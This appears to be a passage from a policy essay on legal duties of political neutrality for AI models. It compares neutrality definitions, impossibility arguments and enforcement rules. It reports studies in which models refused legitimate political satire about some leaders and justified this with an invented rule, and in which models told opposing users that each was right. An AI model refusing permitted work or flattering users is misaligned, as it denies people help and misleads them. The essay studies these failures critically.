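Defenders of the range-of-views standard can reply that leaving the belief out would be worse. A reader who thinks fraud is common would not learn why others disagree, and might conclude that the assistant was hiding something. They can also point out that experts are sometimes wrong, as the early finding on minority turnout shows. An assistant that left out every challenge to that finding in 2017 would have confidently misled people.

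The other side replies that an assistant can mention a belief without treating it as one of the reasonable answers. That seems right for a claim about how often something happens, provided the assistant describes the belief in terms its holders would recognise and includes the most defensible related argument. Here, that argument is that polling staff who do not check identity are unlikely to catch an impersonator, so known cases may understate the true number. Some people who believe fraud is common would accept that as a fair version of their view, but others would reject it, and a regulator that wanted accurate answers would have to let an assistant pass without their approval.

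## Whether the definitions can be met together

An Ofcom official, a Wikipedia editor and a panel of voters could read the same answer on photo ID and disagree about whether it is neutral, because they would be applying different definitions. Five definitions are in use, and each sets a simple condition:

- Symmetry: the assistant gives equally good help with mirrored requests from opposite sides.
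- Equal share: each side gets the same amount of space in an answer.
- Evidence weighting: each view's share of the space matches its share of support in the evidence or among experts.
- Range of views: every reasonable position gets some space.
- Perceived slant: readers who rate the answer's lean give it an average close to zero.

### Three answers, five scores

Suppose three assistants answer the question "Should voters have to show photo ID?" One of them sticks to research findings:

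> Strict ID laws do not seem to reduce fraud, and impersonation seems rare. The laws do not seem to stop people from voting either.

Another gives each camp twelve words:

> Supporters say photo ID prevents fraud and helps people trust elections. Opponents say it keeps eligible citizens from voting and solves no problem.

The last one lists the five positions from the previous section's invented survey:

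Some people want every voter to show photo ID, and some also want proof of citizenship. Some would require photo ID only if the state issued free cards. Some would accept a document without a photo. Some would check identity only at registration.

The table scores each answer from 0 to 100, with 80 as the pass mark. The equal-share scores come from counting words. In the findings answer, 15 words help opponents of photo ID and 11 help supporters, so it scores 11/15 of 100, or 73. The range scores come from counting positions, and the other scores are invented. Symmetry is scored as if a supporter and an opponent had each asked whether they were right and got the same text.

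| Condition | Findings | Two camps | Five positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 65 | 95 | 85 |
| Equal share | 73 | 100 | 54 |
| Evidence weighting | 95 | 20 | 30 |
| Range of views | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Perceived slant (100 = none seen) | 70 | 90 | 75 |

No answer passes every test. The two-camp answer passes three, more than either of the others, but it is the least accurate. It includes the claims that photo ID may prevent fraud and that it may keep citizens from voting, and Cantoni and Pons found neither effect. Because the research contradicts one claim from each camp, a test that only compares how the answer treats the camps doesn't detect the errors.

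Equal share and evidence weighting conflict whenever the evidence is lopsided. With two views, equal share gives each half the space, which matches the evidence only if each has half the support. Nearly all the evidence suggests impersonation is rare, so no answer of any length about how common it is can meet both definitions. The two don't conflict on questions of value, because evidence weighting requires nothing there.

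Equal share is also ambiguous when there are more than two positions. Three of the five positions on photo ID would require it and two would not. If each camp gets half the answer, each position in the larger camp gets a sixth and each position in the smaller one gets a quarter. If each position gets a fifth, the camp that would require photo ID gets three fifths. A law would have to specify whether camps or positions get equal shares.

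The range-of-views standard is similarly ambiguous about whether more popular viewpoints should count for more. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OvertonBench, found six viewpoints on gun control among its participants. An answer that covered only the most common one, held by about 61%, and a mixed position held by about 5% would score 0.33 if every viewpoint counted equally, but about 0.66 if each counted in proportion to its supporters.

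Covering many views may also conflict with being seen as neutral, but the evidence is weak. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality across seven models, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time.

A longer answer on photo ID, of about 100 words, could meet most of the conditions. It could report the findings on fraud and turnout, list all five positions and give the two camps equal space. This works because the main findings do not strongly favour either camp. It would not work on a question like how common impersonation is, and the answer would be too long for a user who wanted a single spoken sentence.

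Stray and colleagues considered requiring answers that persuade nobody, which might avoid the choice among the five definitions. They rejected the idea because the assistant would have to hide exactly the facts most likely to change the user's mind. For example, the assistant could not tell someone who supported photo ID laws only to prevent fraud that the laws seem to have no effect on it.

Putting several conditions into one definition does not help much either. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes an audit in which language models judged encyclopedia articles against eight conditions, including presenting significant viewpoints proportionally, separating facts from opinions and not exaggerating fringe views. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without the definition in the instructions, the models gave exactly the same rating 86% of the time. Perhaps the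 definition matched how the models already judged neutrality. If so, a regulator with a more unusual definition would need to check that its grader model was applying it.

### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue on philosophical and technical grounds that no assistant could be fully neutral, even if everyone agreed on a definition.

The philosophical part begins with the argument that anyone who asks for neutrality already favours tolerance and civility over their alternatives. There is also no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too. Staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. For example, an assistant that refuses to discuss photo ID benefits people who are happy with the current law. Finally, nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its developer's motives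 are hidden.

Training data and human raters both pass people's biases on to a model, and even one that is neutral on average could give a particular user a slanted answer.

The point about tolerance is the least troubling for a law on political answers. Supporters and opponents of photo ID mostly accept that the other side may argue its case, so a standard that assumes tolerance favours neither side. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance. The point about moderate views is harder to answer, because some people on both sides reject the compromise of requiring free ID cards.

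Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Four apply to a single output, three to a whole system and one to the "ecosystem" of all the AI systems people use.

| Level | Approximation | What it could mean for photo ID | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user gets no help |
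| Output | Avoidance | It lists the states that require ID but does not discuss whether they should | The fact it chooses may hint at a side |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable position | Somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and the answer may be long |
| Output | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The slant remains |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer, whatever their politics | The shared answer may be slanted |
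| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own politics | Users hear less from the other side |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes what it knows about the assistant's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Assistants with different leanings compete | Many people may use only one |

An assistant could not meet all eight definitions at once. If a supporter and an opponent of photo ID ask the same question, uniform neutrality requires the same answer for both, while reflective neutrality requires different ones. Reflective neutrality gives users control, but it is odd to call it neutral when the supporter might never see the finding on fraud.

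Neutrality through diversity best fits American free speech law, since the government would not have to judge any answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results give some idea of how well it might work. The average model covered about 39% of the viewpoints on a question, while the eight models' answers combined covered 69%. Hardly anyone reads eight answers, and although doing so would help a lot, it would still leave out nearly a third of the viewpoints.

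### Whether a minimum is still possible

Full neutrality is impossible, but that alone doesn't rule out a legal duty to meet a minimum standard. Tap water is never completely pure, but a law can still limit the lead in it.

The comparison with water has a weakness, because chemists agree on which of two samples contains more lead, while the five definitions often disagree about which of two answers is more neutral. For example, the two-camp answer on photo ID is more neutral than the findings answer under the equal-share definition but less neutral under the evidence-weighting definition. Raz's idea of degrees works within one definition, but it provides no way to weigh one definition against another.

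An assistant that told everybody "Yes, and only people who plan to cheat could disagree" would fail all five definitions. A law could forbid answers like that without settling which definition is right, but it would set a very low minimum and would probably allow an answer that calmly left out an important finding.

Some evidence suggests that developers could meet a more demanding standard. For each of 20 issues, Stray and colleagues found a kind of answer that scored above 0.60 for approval on both sides. They had eight kinds to choose from, so the result shows what is achievable rather than what an ordinary assistant does.

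Fisher, the first author of the impossibility paper, later worked on a practical standard. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), she and her coauthors interviewed senior experts, turned their reasoning into written standards and built grader models to apply them to AI answers about the news. On neutrality, the experts who tried the standards had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, meaning they disagreed about 28% as much as they would have by chance. The grader model's verdicts matched the experts' consensus fairly well, scoring 0.86 out of 1.

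These figures show that people can apply a standard of neutrality fairly consistently, but a group can also apply a slanted standard consistently. Goldfarb and colleagues chose experts with different outlooks to reduce that risk. When experts still disagreed deeply, a larger group took over and decided by majority vote if necessary. The researchers also accept that expert judgment is most reliable where people get regular feedback on their mistakes. Experts judging neutrality get little such feedback, because no later event proves that an answer was slanted.

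The impossibility argument is more damaging to the idea that the minimum itself could be neutral. Someone has to choose the definition, and any choice helps one side. The claim that photo ID prevents fraud, for example, would get half the answer under equal share and much less under evidence weighting. Legislators can still choose, as they do when they write any law, but they can't claim that their choice is neutral.

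### No unaltered model to go back to

Some rules assume an answer has an original version that somebody can tamper with. Executive Order 14319 tells developers not to let models "manipulate" responses, and the FTC's proposal is about the "suppression" of accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that no original version exists. In the strict technical sense, a model is accurate if its predictions match the patterns in its training text, whether or not the text is true.

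The three groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. But they call accuracy an "incoherent" idea when applied to a language model's behaviour as a whole, much as it would be for a search engine's algorithm. Most requests have many possible responses and no single correct one.

A regulator could reply that it can compare the finished assistant with the model before post-training, but research on that comparison is mixed. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that models often take fairly neutral positions before post-training and lean further left after it. But Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 leaned the same way at both stages. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that post-training had left the model's internal partisan structure intact.

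Even a clear difference between the versions would show only what post-training had changed. Suppose that, on a scale from −100 (left) to +100 (right), a model scores −30 before post-training and −10 afterwards. The developer has shifted its answers by 20 points for a political reason. A rule against altering outputs might count this as a breach, even though most people would say the developer had made the model more neutral.

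A better reply is that many rules can be applied without an original version for comparison. Ofcom decides whether a programme was duly impartial without comparing it with an unedited one. Likewise, an official could fault an answer on photo ID for omitting the finding on fraud without claiming that anybody had removed it. The no-baseline argument therefore works against bans on altering or suppressing outputs, but not against rules about what an answer must contain.

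### Answers that change

An assistant's answers vary between attempts, between users and over the course of a conversation. Each kind of variation makes a duty of neutrality harder to enforce, but not impossible.

A regulator can allow for random variation by setting a maximum failure rate. If it collects 300 independent answers to a question and none fails, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. A user who gets a bad answer may still feel cheated, but regulators of food and medicines also accept small failure rates.

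Variation between users is more serious, because it can hide a slant from some tests. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which introduced the PluralEval benchmark, found that models presented a narrower range of views once a user's belief was revealed. Suppose an assistant tells supporters of photo ID that they are right, and tells opponents that they are right too. It passes a symmetry test because it helps both groups equally well, and its average slant is zero, but neither group gets a balanced answer. A tester can catch this by stating different beliefs and scoring each answer separately.

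Conversations may be less of a problem than they seem. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through four-stage role-play conversations and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). No model's average moved by more than 8.5 points from the first stage to the last. The averages cover 20 scenarios, so they could hide bigger changes in single conversations. Playing a role is also different from talking to a user who keeps demanding agreement.

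An assistant has no fixed catalogue of texts, so officials would have to list arguments instead. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing them. If an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have a position that represents it. With room for five positions, only a group with at least 20% of the population is guaranteed one. Guaranteeing one to a group with 5% would require room for 20.

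This might work for photo ID, because pollsters regularly ask about it, but it would not work for a new question. Wikipedia's editors can spend weeks deciding which positions on a subject are too marginal to include, while an assistant has to decide in seconds, on any subject a user brings up.

### Whose political spectrum

A list of arguments written for American users might not suit users in other countries. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms, tested how models treat political criticism in different countries. Meta funds the Board through a trust it does not control.

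The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies. It covered five places that actively punish criticism of people in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026, the researchers sent each model seven requests about each of four targets per place, such as a named leader or the government in general. They made each request five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts, of which 13,524 produced a response. They wrote in English and connected from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

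Two of the seven requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones, Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%. Grok 4 Fast never refused.

When the researchers asked for flyers against named leaders, Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals cited a rule against criticising any political leader, even though it wrote the flyers against Trump and King Charles.

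The same model had scored 94% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness the previous November. The two tests differ in several ways. For example, the Oversight Board used a generic system prompt, while Anthropic used Claude's own. Anthropic's test also compares how a model treats opposing American political positions, and a model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike while treating Trump and Xi very differently.

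Whether the results show bias depends on the baseline. If the baseline is equal treatment of all rulers, Sonnet 4.5 fails and GPT-5.2 passes. The Oversight Board's baseline was international human rights law, which protects political criticism everywhere, and it used ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation, to help classify the ten places. GPT-5.2 also falls short by that standard, since it refused nearly a quarter of legitimate requests. If the baseline were the range of views that people may express in the country concerned, a refusal to mock the Thai king would look normal, because Thai law forbids such mockery.

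When the models gave a yes or no answer, they were more likely to answer that users should support the governments of the permissive places. A Chinese official could call that a Western bias. A supporter of evidence weighting would reply that governments' human rights records differ, and that praising them all equally would be false balance. The models were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest in the restrictive places. Risk came up in the reasoning in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for the permissive places. Concern for a protester's safety may be sensible, but it does not explain why a model would refuse to help someone in Brisbane write a limerick.

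The Oversight Board could not determine why the models behaved as they did. Repressive laws cannot be the whole explanation, because Taiwan, which is free, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions could each have contributed.

Language can also change the baseline. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by American university researchers who asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that people do not generally consider China one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the answers.

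Even within one country, a single left-right scale doesn't capture every political disagreement. In Stray and colleagues' data, Americans' views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main divide between liberals and conservatives. Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting the list of reasonable views vary with the group whose opinions it represents. That would make the choice of baseline visible, but a regulator would still have to decide which group's list applied to a Thai student in Ohio who asked about Thailand's king.

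### Intent, process, outcome or disclosure

Legislators must also decide what an official has to prove. They could base the duty on what the developer intended, on the steps it took, on how the assistant answers or on what the developer tells users. Suppose four assistants lean against photo ID to the same degree, for different reasons.

| What the developer did | Intent rule | Process rule | Outcome rule | Disclosure rule |
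|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly told the assistant to oppose photo ID | Breach | Possible breach | Breach | Breach |
| Gave the same instruction and told users | Breach | Possible breach | Breach | No breach |
| Never tested for slant, and the training data caused it | No breach | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Tested for slant but could remove only part of it | No breach | No breach | Breach | No breach if it published the results |

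An intent rule fits most people's idea of wrongdoing, and a written instruction can prove intent. Without one, the official has little evidence of it. *The Neutral Mask* points out that bias in a model's output does not reveal how or why it arose, and the Oversight Board had the same difficulty after collecting more than 13,000 responses. An intent rule also misses every accidental slant, however large.

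A process rule requires the developer to look for problems and try to fix them. The Oversight Board recommends a similar approach, with checks at every stage from choosing training data to releasing the product, and a published policy on how the company responds to government demands. An official can inspect the records without deciding what a neutral answer is. Unlike an intent rule, a process rule doesn't reward a company for not looking for problems. But a company can complete every step and still release a slanted assistant, and a company that treats the tests as a formality may produce the same records as one that takes them seriously.

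An outcome rule covers what users get, including slants that nobody planned. It works best when the outcome is easy to recognise. Reviewers in the Oversight Board's study almost always agreed on whether a response was a refusal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96, and the automatic classifier agreed with them 97% of the time. Goldfarb and colleagues' experts reached only 0.72 on neutrality, so a company accused of slant would have more room to dispute the verdict. *Chilling Political Dissent*, from the conservative think tank AEI, praised the Oversight Board for gathering data and noted that all but one of the FTC's examples of distorted output were hypothetical.

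But an outcome rule treats the saboteur and the careful developer in the table identically. It also depends on the choice of definition and baseline. And it covers only the questions in the test, so an assistant that does well on photo ID could still do badly on postal voting.

A disclosure rule avoids most of these choices, because an official only has to compare a company's statement with its records. Fisher and colleagues propose one such disclosure, a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break down an assistant's leanings on economic and social issues, describe their likely sources and come in different versions for different countries. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation would probably object to making this label compulsory in the US, since they prefer disclosures of plain fact, such as the text of a system prompt. Benchmark results might count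 as facts one day, but the groups think today's benchmarks are too unreliable to require. For now, they suggest using them to check claims that developers already make.

Companies should not leave the disclosure to the assistant. The Oversight Board wants users to get a clear notice when a legal restriction or company policy has affected an answer, but it warns that models' own explanations are unreliable. Sonnet 4.5's supposed rule about political leaders is an example of such an explanation. A notice based on the company's records would be more trustworthy, but if an assistant's views on photo ID came from web pages, the company may have no record of that to disclose.
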